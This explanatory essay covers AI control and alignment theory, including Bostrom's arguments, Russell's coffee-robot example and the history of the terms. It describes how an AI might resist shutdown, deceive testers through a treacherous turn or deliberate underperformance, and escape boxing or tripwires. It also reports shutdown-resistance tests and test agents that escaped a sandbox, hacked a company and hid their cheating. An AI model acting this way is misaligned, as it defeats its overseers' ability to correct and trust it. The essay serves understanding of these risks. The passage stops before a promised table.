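# The control problem and the alignment problem: what the terms mean for superintelligence risk

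## Why would a superintelligence be dangerous?

"The control problem" and "the alignment problem" are the usual names for what could go wrong with AI far more capable than people. In its best-known sense, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the control problem is how the makers of such an AI can ensure that it realises their goals. The alignment problem is how to build AI that pursues the goals its designers intend. Some researchers use the terms as synonyms, some treat alignment as part of control, and others treat them as separate problems. All of them start from roughly the same argument for why such an AI would be dangerous, and that argument doesn't depend on the AI hating anyone.

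A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) counts scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among those tasks. The chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify because it can only play chess. Corporations and the scientific community can do things that no individual could, but they do not qualify either, because they are not unified enough to count as one intellect. For example, nobody can have a conversation with the scientific community as a whole. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the problem for two decades, uses a slightly stricter definition. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) reserves the word for AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic and military ones.

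No AI system as of late 2026 meets either definition. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a leading safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, said the risk from existing models was low. Hubinger also put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10 percent, and said that Anthropic still didn't know how to align a superintelligence.

An agent is a system that chooses actions in order to bring about outcomes. A chess program is an agent within the game of chess. Bostrom expected a general superintelligence to be an agent in the wider world, because it could take the initiative and make its own plans. Researchers often say that such a system "wants" something, as shorthand for saying that it has a goal. In MIRI's usage, a system has a goal if it persistently changes the world in ways that lead to one particular long-term outcome, whether or not it feels anything.

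### From a harmless goal to a harmful plan

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that we can't count on a highly intelligent machine to be wise, or to drop a foolish or cruel goal once it understands what it is doing. His orthogonality thesis is that an agent at almost any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal, meaning a goal that it pursues for its own sake. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Because this skill can serve any end, an agent could be superb at planning and care only about counting the grains of sand on one beach.

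Bostrom allowed some exceptions to his thesis. A very simple system might not have the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. A more serious objection from moral philosophy is that there may be moral facts, and that anyone who fully grasps them may be moved to act on them. Bostrom answered that the thesis could survive even then, because an agent might plan brilliantly and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp those facts.

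The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, not how likely they are. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that worried writers go from "bad goals are possible" to "we should expect almost no relationship between intelligence and goals", and so overstate the chance of hostile AI. This is a fair criticism of anyone who makes that inference. Bostrom did add a claim about likelihood, that a machine with a simple goal such as calculating pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare. But this was a guess about engineering, made before developers trained AI on a large part of everything people have written.

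Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that some of a superintelligence's behaviour is predictable even if its final goal could be almost anything, because certain intermediate aims help with nearly every final goal. If Anyone Builds It's *Instrumental Convergence*, a web page that accompanies a book on the danger of superintelligence, makes a comparison with drivers who have different destinations, almost all of whom have to stop for fuel.

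Bostrom listed five intermediate aims that would help an agent pursue many different goals. An agent has a reason to avoid being shut down, since it can then keep working on its goal. It also has a reason to keep its goal as it is, since a future version with a different goal would work on something else. Greater intelligence, better technology and more resources also tend to help. But an agent might not pursue all of these aims. It might change its own goal so that others can trust its promises, for example, or find expansion too difficult to be worthwhile if it is surrounded by rivals of equal strength. Knowing the intermediate aims is also not enough to predict which plan the agent will choose to reach them.

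Bostrom combines the two theses in an example in which developers give a superintelligence the single final goal of calculating as many decimals of pi as it can.

1. Faster and more numerous computers produce more decimals, so the system has a reason to acquire hardware, energy and raw materials. The decimals never run out, so it never has enough.
2. People might switch the system off or give it another goal. Either would mean fewer decimals, so it has a reason to stop them from doing so.
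3. People also occupy land, use energy and consist of matter, all of which could go into computers.
4. While the system depends on people, it gets more decimals by cooperating with them. Once it expects more decimals from destroying humanity than from cooperating, the same goal recommends destruction.

The fourth step is the worst, because developers could not have predicted what came next from the system's earlier good behaviour.

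A modest goal offers less protection than it seems. Bostrom considered an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to check repeatedly that there really are 32. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but the agent has no reason to stop if it cares about nothing else and loses nothing by checking.

### Two places to intervene

The pi calculator does harm because its goal gives it a reason to and it is powerful enough to succeed. MIRI similarly separates the claim that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would have a motive to disempower humanity from the claim that it would be able to. The catastrophe requires both motive and ability. A pi calculator would leave people alone if it also cared a great deal about them, and it would be unable to harm them if it could not affect anything outside a sealed room.

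The claim about a superintelligence's ability rests mostly on speed. MIRI suggests picturing it as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than ordinary people and never sleep. MIRI concedes that this nation would not invent things ten thousand times faster, since experiments take time, but still expects a conflict with humans to end like one between a modern army and an eleventh-century army. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that confining a superintelligence might not work, because it might persuade its handlers to let it out even if it could only exchange text with them.

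People can therefore try to shape what the system wants or limit what it can do. Bostrom calls the first approach "motivation selection" and the second "capability control", and his control problem covers both. The alignment problem covers only the first. Some researchers now use "AI control" in a narrower sense, to mean keeping the use of an AI safe even if its goals are bad, which excludes alignment. A claim of progress on "control" can thus refer to the whole problem or only to the part outside alignment.

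### Does a capable AI need goals of its own?

The most common objection to these arguments is that they treat machines like animals. The neuroscientist Tony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that people associate intelligence with a will to dominate because the two went together in primate evolution. In their view, natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, but AI never went through that process, so its intelligence can serve whatever goals people set, and it has no reason to want power.

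Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, described a toy decision problem in a public exchange preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off, and the robot can press a button that disables the person. If the chance of being switched off is *p*, the robot delivers the coffee with probability 1 − *p* if it leaves the person alone, and with certainty if it presses the button. Pressing the button is therefore the better choice whenever *p* is above zero, and the robot needs no instinct to reach that result.

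LeCun replied that nobody would build such a robot without safeguards in its objective, and that its interest in staying on would end anyway once the coffee had arrived. Zador added that attacking people is a risky way of getting coffee, since they would fight back. If harming the person in the toy problem carries a penalty *c*, measured in coffees, the robot presses the button only if *p* is greater than *c*. Designers can therefore make the robot safe by making *c* large enough. Russell did not dispute this, but objected that designers leave things out of the objective all the time, and gave the example of Facebook, which had for years selected content to maximise clicks. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who moderated, concluded that the disagreement came down to whether people can handle the mismatch between an AI's objective and their own values, which is the alignment problem.

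A newer version of the doubt begins from how AI models behave in practice. In a January 2026 essay quoted and discussed in *On the Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei objected to the assumption that AI models must single-mindedly pursue one coherent, narrow goal. He wrote that Anthropic's researchers had found them "vastly more psychologically complex". Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure something close to this in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They gave models the same tasks repeatedly, then split the errors into a part that stays the same across attempts (bias) and a part that changes (variance). A model that steadily pursued a wrong goal would show mostly bias. Larger models had a higher share of variance in some experiments and a lower share in others, so the researchers doubt that scale alone will eliminate it. They expect AI with such variable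 errors to cause something like industrial accidents, and less often to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

MIRI replies that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same thing as behaving in a goal-oriented way. To finish a long project, a system has to notice each obstacle, find a way around it and keep going, and a system that reliably does this is already behaving as if it had a goal. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which has no feelings about winning but changes its plan at once when an opponent blocks it, and never goes easy on anyone. MIRI notes that people who found ChatGPT aimless also found it bad at long tasks, and thinks these were the same observation. Companies want AI that can finish long tasks, so they will build systems that behave this way. Such a system would treat shutdown as another obstacle to finishing its task, even if it had no survival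 instinct.

This is a good answer to Zador and LeCun, and a partial one to the newer doubt. Hägele and colleagues measured how models fail, but developers who want models to finish long projects have a strong incentive to train that kind of failure away. Events in 2026 also lend some support to MIRI's argument. Between May and July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in an isolated software environment got onto the internet and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Some of their tasks were impossible without cheating, and some agents cheated and tried to hide it. These agents persisted despite obstacles, though they were pursuing tasks that people had assigned.

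Tests of whether models resist shutdown are harder to interpret. The philosopher David Thorstad reviews them in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). In the most thorough test, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, all from 2025, avoided the shutdown 88 to 95 percent of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut that to 2 percent or less in two of them, but only to 72 percent in the third, Grok 4. When researchers at Google DeepMind later told three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down, the resistance disappeared, so much of it may have been confusion about which instruction took priority.

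MIRI's reply also leaves a gap, which Thorstad (2026) describes in a companion paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. The paper separates three claims: that power would help agents reach their goals, that agents will therefore seek power, and that they will seek it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The first does not establish the second, let alone the third. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no chance of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. An AI with several goals might hold back for similar reasons. Thorstad points out that even GPT-4o, an old model, refused to give everyone tumours for the sake of research when asked to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly. MIRI would not accept this as evidence, because a system can pass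 an ethics test without having the values it tests.

Thorstad and MIRI disagree less about the logic of power than about whether developers are likely to produce an AI that cares enough about people not to seek power. The bank robber may also be the wrong comparison for a superintelligence. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, used formal decision theory and found that instrumental convergence contains some truth but is often of little use for prediction, because it is not always clear which of an agent's options gives it more power unless its final goals are known. Tarsney found the thesis more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

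## What is the control problem?

People worried about controlling intelligent machines before the term "control problem" existed. In a 1951 radio talk, the mathematician Alan Turing suggested that machines might come to think better than people do, and imagined keeping them subservient by cutting the power at the right moments. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, raised a different concern in 1960. He wrote that if people use a machine whose workings they cannot effectively interfere with, they had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire". Russell's *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* quotes both men.

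In a 1959 lecture, the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the Second World War, predicted that machines able to design better machines would take over all the problems of science and technology. He thought the result might be a utopia or the extermination of humanity, so the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, lists the lecture as an early argument for giving such machines human-friendly goals.

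In a better-known remark, from a 1965 paper, Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, could design even better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion". It would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo points out that people who quote this sentence often omit the condition. They also tend to omit the paper's opening claim that human survival depends on building such a machine soon.

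Under the proviso, people learn how to control the machine by asking it, after it already exists. This is awkward because a machine that answers honestly is already close to safe, and a hostile one could give bad advice.

### Bostrom's definition

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argues instead that people need a solution before the machine exists. The book also gives the best-known definition of the control problem, which is how the sponsor of a project to develop superintelligence can ensure that the project, if it succeeds, produces a superintelligence that would realise the sponsor's goals. The sponsor could be a single person, humanity as a whole or anything in between. The definition doesn't require the goals to be good, so a tyrant whose superintelligence faithfully carried out tyrannical goals would have solved the problem.

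Bostrom divides the control problem into two principal–agent problems. In economics, a principal is someone who appoints an agent to act on their behalf. Problems arise when the two have different interests and the agent knows more about the work than the principal does. A commentary on Bostrom's book from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) gives the example of hiring someone to find you a house. The agent wants the fee and won't have to live in the house, and you can't see how many houses the agent looked at.

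One of the two problems is that a developer might sabotage the sponsor's project or use it for private ends. Employers know this kind of problem well, and Bostrom lists ordinary remedies such as background checks, careful records of software changes, and independent auditors. These take time and money, so a project that believes it is in a close race may skimp on them.

The other problem is between the developers and the AI, with the superintelligence itself as the agent. Bostrom thinks this problem needs entirely new techniques. He uses the term "the control problem" somewhat inconsistently. His definition covers both problems, but in a summary box in the same chapter he applies the term only to the one between developers and AI. IEET follows the narrower use.

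### Why good behaviour proves little

Bostrom argues that testing an AI on a small scale before trusting it with more fails if the AI can plan strategically. An employer who has doubts about a new employee can use this approach by starting them on small tasks and watching how they do. Engineers use it for most technologies, running laboratory tests and small trials before a gradual release.

Suppose developers keep an AI in a closed test environment and will release it only if it behaves well. A friendly AI will behave well, but so will a hostile AI that understands the arrangement, because it can do more for its goals once it is out. If both would pass the test with near certainty, a pass barely changes the odds that the AI is hostile. Tests of ability have a similar weakness, since an AI might fail the harder ones on purpose to avoid causing alarm. Bostrom calls a switch from cooperation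 to attack, like the pi calculator's, the "treacherous turn".

The AI need not have been deceptive from the start. In another of Bostrom's examples, an AI's final goal is to make its sponsor happy. For a long time the best way to do this is to give helpful answers and earn the sponsor money, and the AI does so sincerely. Its goal never changes, but it eventually becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better.

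Bostrom expected people to find a good safety record persuasive anyway. As driverless vehicles and military robots get smarter, they will have fewer accidents, and people will conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. The next system could be an exception even if this was true of every system they had seen. The technology writer Kevin Kelly reasoned in roughly this way in a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 13*, an online reading-group guide to the book. He wrote that AIs had not yet made a decision their creators regretted, and that engineers would change the algorithms of any that did.

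Kelly's record cannot settle the matter, for the reason Bostrom gives. But Bostrom's argument also rests on an uncertain assumption that an AI will become good at deception before anyone catches it deceiving badly. If clumsy attempts come first, developers will get a warning, and the outcome will then depend on whether they act on it.

### Limiting what the AI can do

Bostrom describes four kinds of capability control. The simplest is boxing, which means limiting the AI's contact with the outside world to a few approved channels. Developers would give it no robotic arms and no network connection. Even then, the AI might affect nearby receivers by moving electrons in its circuits to generate radio waves. A metal mesh around the machine would prevent this, but most people would not have thought to add one, and Bostrom wonders how many other weaknesses nobody has noticed.

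The AI might also talk its handlers into letting it out, as Bostrom warned in 2003. Developers could allow it only plain text, or only yes-or-no answers, but each restriction makes it less useful, and a completely sealed AI would be no use. Even studying it from outside would give it a way to influence people, because it could malfunction in whatever way made engineers most likely to build another AI with similar goals. Bostrom still recommends boxing as an extra precaution, since it is easy, works alongside most other methods and is unlikely to make things worse. Russell is more dismissive, noting that nobody has yet invented a firewall that is secure against ordinary humans.

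Incentive methods leave the AI able to do harm but place it in an environment where cooperating serves its goals. A charitable foundation obeys the law whatever its mission, because the state could otherwise fine it or close it. An AI among other AIs of similar strength might cooperate for the same reason. This works only while there is a balance of power, and even then the AI may achieve little for its sponsor. Bostrom compares this to endowing a foundation and letting a random word generator choose its mission, which would not endanger humanity but would waste the money.

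Developers could also reward the AI directly. In Bostrom's most detailed scheme, the AI's final goal is to receive secret strings of numbers, called reward tokens, which the developers hold and can destroy. The first token is worth 99 percent of all the value the AI could ever get, the next is worth 99 percent of what remains, and so on. Suppose cooperating carries less than a 1 percent risk of losing the next token, while rebelling carries at least a 2 percent risk.

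- If the AI cooperates, the next token alone is worth more than 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 to it.
- If the AI rebels, it can expect at most 0.98, even if a successful rebellion brings every token there is and a failed one brings none.

Cooperation has a slightly higher expected value, and the same comparison applies to each later token. But the result depends on how much the AI trusts its operators. If it saw a 5 percent chance that they would never give it the tokens, cooperation would be worth at most 0.95, and a rebellion with a 2 percent risk of failure would have a higher expected value. Bostrom adds that the operators must be able to tell whether the AI's work is really in their interest, which may be hard. The scheme also isn't purely capability control, because the developers first have to give the AI a desire for tokens.

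A stranger incentive does not require humans to reward the AI. An AI might think it is living in a computer simulation whose makers could be rewarding good behaviour. If its goal were modest enough for the simulators to satisfy, it might cooperate in case they do, even when it could take over the world. Bostrom calls this "anthropic capture" and admits that it is esoteric.

Stunting limits the AI's mind, for example with slow hardware, little memory or a narrow supply of information. Bostrom's dilemma is that an AI stunted too little may work out how to make itself smarter, while one stunted too much is just ordinary software. Restricting its information is also less effective than it sounds, because an AI that had seen only data on peptide chemistry could infer a good deal about the instruments that produced the data and the people who chose what to measure. Even if a heavily stunted AI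 is safe, somebody else can still build one without the limits.

The last method is the tripwire, a hidden test that shuts the system down at the first sign of danger. Developers could install a fake internet connection that switches off any AI that tries to use it. Other tripwires could respond to a sudden jump in ability, or to signs in the AI's internal processing that it has begun to hide its intentions. Detecting hidden intentions would give developers an early warning of the treacherous turn, which they would otherwise lack. But Bostrom notes that this requires them to understand the system's internal processing, and some neural networks are too opaque for that. A full superintelligence might also find its way around any tripwire humans devise. Even a perfect tripwire would not help if impatient managers made a token change and switched the system back on.

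Brian Clegg reviewed Bostrom's book mostly favourably but thought that Bostrom had neglected simpler measures. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 13*, Clegg suggests that people could pull the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station that supplies the AI. Russell answers this kind of proposal, "As if a superintelligent entity would never think of that." Clegg's measure would work against an AI that showed its hostility while it still depended on that power station. But Bostrom worries about an AI that would give nobody a reason to shut it down until it no longer depended on the station.

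### Shaping what the AI wants

The other four methods are forms of motivation selection, which Bostrom considers a way of solving the control problem, just like boxing. He introduces direct specification, in which programmers write the AI's goals or rules themselves, as the most straightforward approach to the problem.

The classic example of direct specification is Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, from a 1942 short story. It forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The law leaves a programmer to decide what counts as harm, and how to weigh a large risk to a few people against a small risk to many. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), a blog post by the philosopher John Danaher, suggests that a robot might obey the law by putting everyone into an artificial coma. Human laws are vague too, but judges and juries can ignore readings that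 no legislator could have wanted.

Programmers could give the AI an outcome to aim for instead of rules, but they would face the same difficulty. An AI told to make people smile might paralyse their facial muscles into permanent grins. To maximise pleasure, an AI would need an exact account of what pleasure is, and a small mistake in that account could lead it to fill the universe with computations that feel nothing.

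Bostrom assumed that programmers would have to define a word like "happiness" in code, down to mathematical operators and memory addresses. Developers now train AI on human writing, so a system can learn how people use the word without being given a definition. But if the orthogonality thesis is right, a superintelligence could know that people did not mean the grins when they said "happiness" and still produce them.

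Domesticity means limiting the scope of the AI's goals. It might be easier to specify how an AI should behave in one narrow situation than in the whole world, so developers could build one whose only goals are to answer questions and otherwise affect the world as little as possible. They would then have to make the AI's measure of a small effect match their own. An AI whose only goal was accuracy might also manipulate people into asking it easier questions. Bostrom favors combining domesticity with boxing, since an AI that doesn't want to leave its box is less likely to look for weaknesses in it.

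With indirect normativity, the developers specify a way of finding the right goals and leave the AI to carry it out. They might ask it to achieve whatever people would have wanted it to achieve after long and careful thought. Bostrom considers this approach very important because it leaves much of the hardest thinking to the superintelligence. In one version, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, wherever those wishes agree. Burden and colleagues (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, point out that the proposal leaves open how much agreement is enough. Danaher objects that a slight error in the procedure could be disastrous if the AI is already too powerful to correct.

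Bostrom's thought experiment about a sealed envelope illustrates a related method, value learning. Someone writes down a set of values, seals them in an envelope and gives an AI the goal of realising whatever is written there. The AI doesn't know what the note contains, but it knows enough about people to guess that "reduce suffering" is more likely than "cover all lakes with plastic bags". It therefore has reason to find out more and to avoid destroying anything that may turn out to matter. The goal still needs careful wording, because if it refers to whatever the envelope contains at any time, the AI could replace the note with one that is easier to satisfy.

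Augmentation avoids the need to design goals. Developers would start with a mind whose motives are already acceptable, such as a detailed computer copy of a human brain, and make it more intelligent. The copying might lose part of the personality, and an ordinary person's decent motives might not survive such a large increase in intelligence. Danaher adds that the result depends on whom developers start with, since augmenting Florence Nightingale is different from augmenting Hitler. Developers who build an AI from scratch also can't use this method.

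### Why Bostrom treats capability control as temporary

None of the eight methods is secure, but Bostrom gives less weight to capability control than to motivation selection, calling it "at best, a temporary and auxiliary measure". Unless people plan to confine a superintelligence forever, they will eventually have to rely on its goals. The limits that make it safe also remove much of the reason for building it, and a rival project may accept fewer of them.

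Capability control can still give developers time for motivation selection. A simple AI may be unable to represent a human value, while a superintelligent one may resist any change to its goals. Developers would therefore like to install the final goals when the AI can understand them but can't yet prevent the change. Stunting might keep the AI at that stage long enough for them to do so.

*Superintelligence 13* compares capability control to slowing down AI research, which helps only if someone uses the time to find a better solution. The guide also says this may be too pessimistic, since a contained AI might help bring about a more stable situation. In *Option control*, Joe Carlsmith likewise thinks limiting a superintelligence's options remains important even if shaping its motives is also necessary.

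### Other definitions of the control problem

In 2015 the researcher Daniel Dewey defined "the superintelligence control problem" as the problem of understanding and managing the risk that a superintelligence might pursue a task through plans whose side effects go against human interests. For example, it might take resources that people need. His statement, reproduced in *The Superintelligence Control Problem* (Conn, 2015), does not mention a sponsor. Dewey distinguished this problem from the dangers that oppressive governments might use superintelligence for violence and that the economic transition might go badly. Under Bostrom's definition, however, an oppressive government that successfully controlled a superintelligence would have solved the control problem.

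Russell defines the AI control problem as ensuring that systems of any level of intelligence "remain strictly under human control". He expects little from confining them, and compares writing enforceable restrictions to writing tax law without loopholes for superintelligent tax evaders. He thinks the most likely source of trouble is a mismatch between the machine's objectives and human ones, so he proposes a machine that aims to realise human values, starts out uncertain what they are and learns about them from people's choices. Such a machine could have a reason to let people switch it off.

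Whether the control problem has been solved for a particular machine can depend on whether we use Russell's definition or Bostrom's. Bostrom uses the word "sovereign" for an AI with an open-ended mandate to act in the world, and notes that its makers could design it to resist any attempt to change its original agenda. If that agenda matched the sponsor's goals, the makers would have solved the control problem as Bostrom defines it, but not as Russell does, because nobody could redirect the AI afterwards.

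Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, describes this difference as one between a narrow and a wide control problem. The narrow problem is how humans can remain in control of an AI once it is superintelligent. The wide problem is how to make sure that the AI turns out to be good by human lights. A benevolent superintelligence that humans did not control would solve only the wide problem, and one that obeyed a cruel government would solve only the narrow one. Müller cites Bostrom for the narrow sense and a later book by Russell for the wide one, but the definitions quoted here suggest nearly the reverse, because Russell's requires continuing human control while Bostrom's requires only that the AI realise its sponsor's goals. Müller adds that the wide problem is also called "value alignment".

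## What is the alignment problem, and how did it become the more common term?

"Value alignment", Müller's other name for the wide control problem, dates back to at least *User-agent value alignment* (Shapiro and Schachter, 2002). Shapiro and Schachter treated a user and a piece of technology as a principal and an agent, as Bostrom later did with developers and a superintelligence. They assumed that the two have different values and see the task in different terms, and that the technology can perceive and do only a limited number of things. They identified conditions required for trust between the two and proved that it is always possible to create those conditions.

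The result is encouraging, but it concerns machines with far fewer options than a superintelligence would have. The paper had little influence. The researcher davidad counted 18 citations of it in his answer to the forum question *Who else prefers "AI alignment" to "AI safety"?* Russell used the phrase in an essay in November 2014, but davidad could not tell whether the paper had led Russell to it.

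### From "Friendly AI" to "aligned"

Russell's essay was a reply to *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that the fear of machines taking over resembles a religious belief. If someone builds cheap killer drones, Lanier wrote, the drones are the problem, and it hardly matters whether teenagers or an algorithm direct them. Russell answered that the main concern is a machine's ability to make good decisions, where "good" is judged by an objective that people have specified. That objective may not match human values, which are very hard to define.

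He gave a mathematical reason why a small mismatch can do a lot of damage. Suppose a system sets the values of several variables, but its objective depends on only some of them. The system will often push the others to extremes, because doing so doesn't set back its objective and may advance it slightly. For example, a system that runs a factory with output as its only objective would accept any amount of pollution for one more unit a day.

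Russell wanted AI researchers to change their aim from pure intelligence to intelligence that is provably aligned with human values. He compared this to nuclear fusion, where containing the reaction is an ordinary part of the research. He also thought the "value alignment problem" would arise for fairly unintelligent systems if they worked among people.

MIRI changed its vocabulary in the same few weeks. Since 2001 it had called its subject "Friendly AI", which it defined as AI whose actions benefit humans and don't harm them. But the word "friendly" suggested that the whole problem was to give a machine kind values, and MIRI wanted a more neutral name that also covered limits on what the machine can do. It still used "Friendly AI" in drafts of its research agenda on 23 October 2014, but had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November. MIRI released the agenda on 23 December, in *Our new technical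 research agenda overview* (2014).

The research agenda *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) calls a smarter-than-human system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". Developers would have to specify beneficial goals formally and build an agent that reliably pursues the goals they give it. They would also need the agent to cooperate while they improve its design, since the first version will contain mistakes. Researchers call an agent that accepts correction and shutdown "corrigible".

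Even the first of these tasks is harder than it sounds. Soares and Fallenstein describe an experiment in which a program that evolved designs by trial and selection had to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a repeating signal. Instead, it turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation that included only the parts that seemed relevant would not have found this solution. Specifying a goal is also difficult, even when it involves no moral question. Developers could define "diamond" as a particular arrangement of atoms, but they would still have to find the atoms in the AI's model of the world, which might be based on quantum physics and not represent atoms directly. For these reasons, Soares and Fallenstein thought tests would not be enough and developers would need a theory of why an aligned system works.

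MIRI gave different answers about whose interests count. A footnote in another version of the agenda, *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, suggests "aligned with the interests of sentient beings" as more careful wording, since nobody should benefit humans at the expense of sentient animals or machines. By July 2016, MIRI was using "aligned" as shorthand for "aligned with the interests of the operators". Later, the word often meant only that people can aim the AI at a task. MIRI's standard example was to have an AI make two strawberries that are identical at the cellular level, without doing anything else strange or disruptive. This task requires almost no moral philosophy, but MIRI thought it included all the main technical obstacles.

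People disagree about who coined the term. By one account from MIRI, Russell and MIRI both wanted to replace "Friendly AI", both disliked Bostrom's "control problem", and settled on "alignment" after Russell suggested it in conversation. Nate Soares, the agenda's first author, skimmed that account and said it didn't quite match what he remembered. Russell, when asked at an event, said he had not coined the term. Davidad traces the term to Russell's essay, from which MIRI supposedly picked it up.

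The essay is an unlikely source for MIRI's own change. Lanier's piece appeared on 14 November, so Russell's reply could have been public for at most six days before MIRI's drafts used the new term. Earlier drafts already contained phrases such as "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers". Several people were already using the ordinary word "aligned", and a private conversation could easily have turned it into the name of a field.

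Russell and MIRI meant different things by "alignment". Russell was concerned with an AI's objectives. MIRI dropped "value" from "value alignment" so that nobody would think teaching an AI human values was the whole problem.

### How Christiano changed terms

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano originally called his blog "AI Control" and described it in *Paul Christiano's AI control blog* as speculation on the design of safe, efficient AI systems. In *AI "safety" vs "control" vs "alignment"*, Christiano (2016) ordered three terms from broadest to narrowest. "Safety" covered all AI risks. "Control" meant ensuring that AI systems try to do the right thing and do not competently pursue the wrong one. "Value alignment" meant understanding how to build AI systems that share human preferences.

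In 2017, Rob Bensinger of MIRI objected to this use of "control" in an email discussion and suggested "AI alignment" as a name for the principal–agent problem between developers and their AI. Bostrom had considered this the harder half of the control problem. Christiano adopted the suggestion and renamed his blog "AI Alignment".

Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, then gave the definition many researchers still use. An AI, A, is aligned with an operator, H, if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". On this definition, solving the alignment problem means learning to build powerful AI that is aligned with its operator. Christiano later called this kind of alignment "intent alignment". It is close to what he had called "control" in a 2016 essay.

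In a postscript, Christiano explains that he changed terms after some people expressed concern about "the control problem". He also thinks the terms differ slightly in meaning. The control problem covers every way of dealing with the fact that an AI might want different things from its operator, while alignment includes only preventing that difference, so it excludes methods such as locking the AI in a secure box. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, teaches this distinction in its textbook.

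Davidad dates the wider success of "AI alignment" to 2018, when the researcher Rohin Shah started the *Alignment Newsletter* and a new website for technical discussion was named the "Alignment Forum". Wikipedia's editors renamed "motivation control" to "alignment" in April 2020, and Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* appeared that October. OpenAI had an alignment team, and DeepMind published papers on alignment. Davidad thinks nearly all current uses of the term derive at least partly from MIRI, but people could adopt it without choosing between MIRI's definition and Christiano's.

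After 2014, Russell instead wrote of "robustly beneficial" and then "provably beneficial" AI, and he subtitled his 2019 book *Human Compatible* *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. He still counted himself among people working on alignment. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he replies to a critic that nobody he knows in the field wants to put one universal set of human values into a machine. His book calls that idea the most common misunderstanding of his proposal.

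### What intent alignment requires

In an example from Christiano, an AI buys apples for its operator because it thinks the operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges. Christiano considers the AI aligned despite this mistake, because it is trying to do what the operator wants.

Philosophers distinguish two readings of a sentence like this. On the *de dicto* reading, it means that A aims to do whatever H wants, which is true here. On the *de re* reading, it means that A is trying to do the particular thing H wants, which is to buy oranges. That is false here because A is buying apples. Christiano intends the *de dicto* reading, so A is aligned but has made a mistake.

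An aligned AI can therefore misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect. It could even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Learning more about H would make A a better assistant, but not a more aligned one. A still has a reason to learn, because it is trying to get H the right fruit. If A is unsure enough, and the choice matters enough, to justify interrupting H, it should ask which kind to buy, though it may misjudge when to interrupt.

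Shah described Christiano's definition as a new way of dividing up the work. Researchers often start by defining the behaviour they want from an AI, then work on getting the AI to behave that way. Christiano's definition instead separates motivation from competence, so developers first build an AI that is trying to help and then make it good at helping. Christiano considers motivation more urgent and expects many of the other problems to need quite different techniques.

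Christiano's definition leaves some serious dangers outside "alignment". A well-meaning AI might give people so much power so quickly that their moral judgement could not keep up. It might also offer them a mistaken moral argument that they find irresistible. These would be failures of competence, but they could do as much harm as a bad motive.

Christiano calls his own definition "extremely imprecise". It is hard to say what an AI is trying to do, even if we know its training objective. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, yet most people are not trying to have as many descendants as possible. It is even harder to say what H wants, and Christiano considers clarifying this to be part of the alignment problem.

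There is also no clear line between an AI that is wrong about what H wants and one that is pursuing something else. Some methods infer a person's goals from their behavior. If such a method assumes that people always act in their own interest, the AI might conclude that a gambling addict wants to lose money, and help the addict lose it. This AI is technically trying to do what H wants, but few people would call it aligned.

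### Four things "aligned" can mean

Much of the confusion about what "alignment" means comes from two distinctions. The first is between an AI trying to do something and succeeding, and the second is between serving what its operator wants and serving the operator's true goals. Combining them gives four possible definitions of alignment, and an AI can meet some of them but not others.

Suppose H asks A to buy fruit for a party. H wants oranges, and H's true goal is for all the guests to have a good time. H does not know that one of them is dangerously allergic to oranges. The table gives three versions of the story. In the first two, A does not know about the allergy either and thinks only about carrying out the request.

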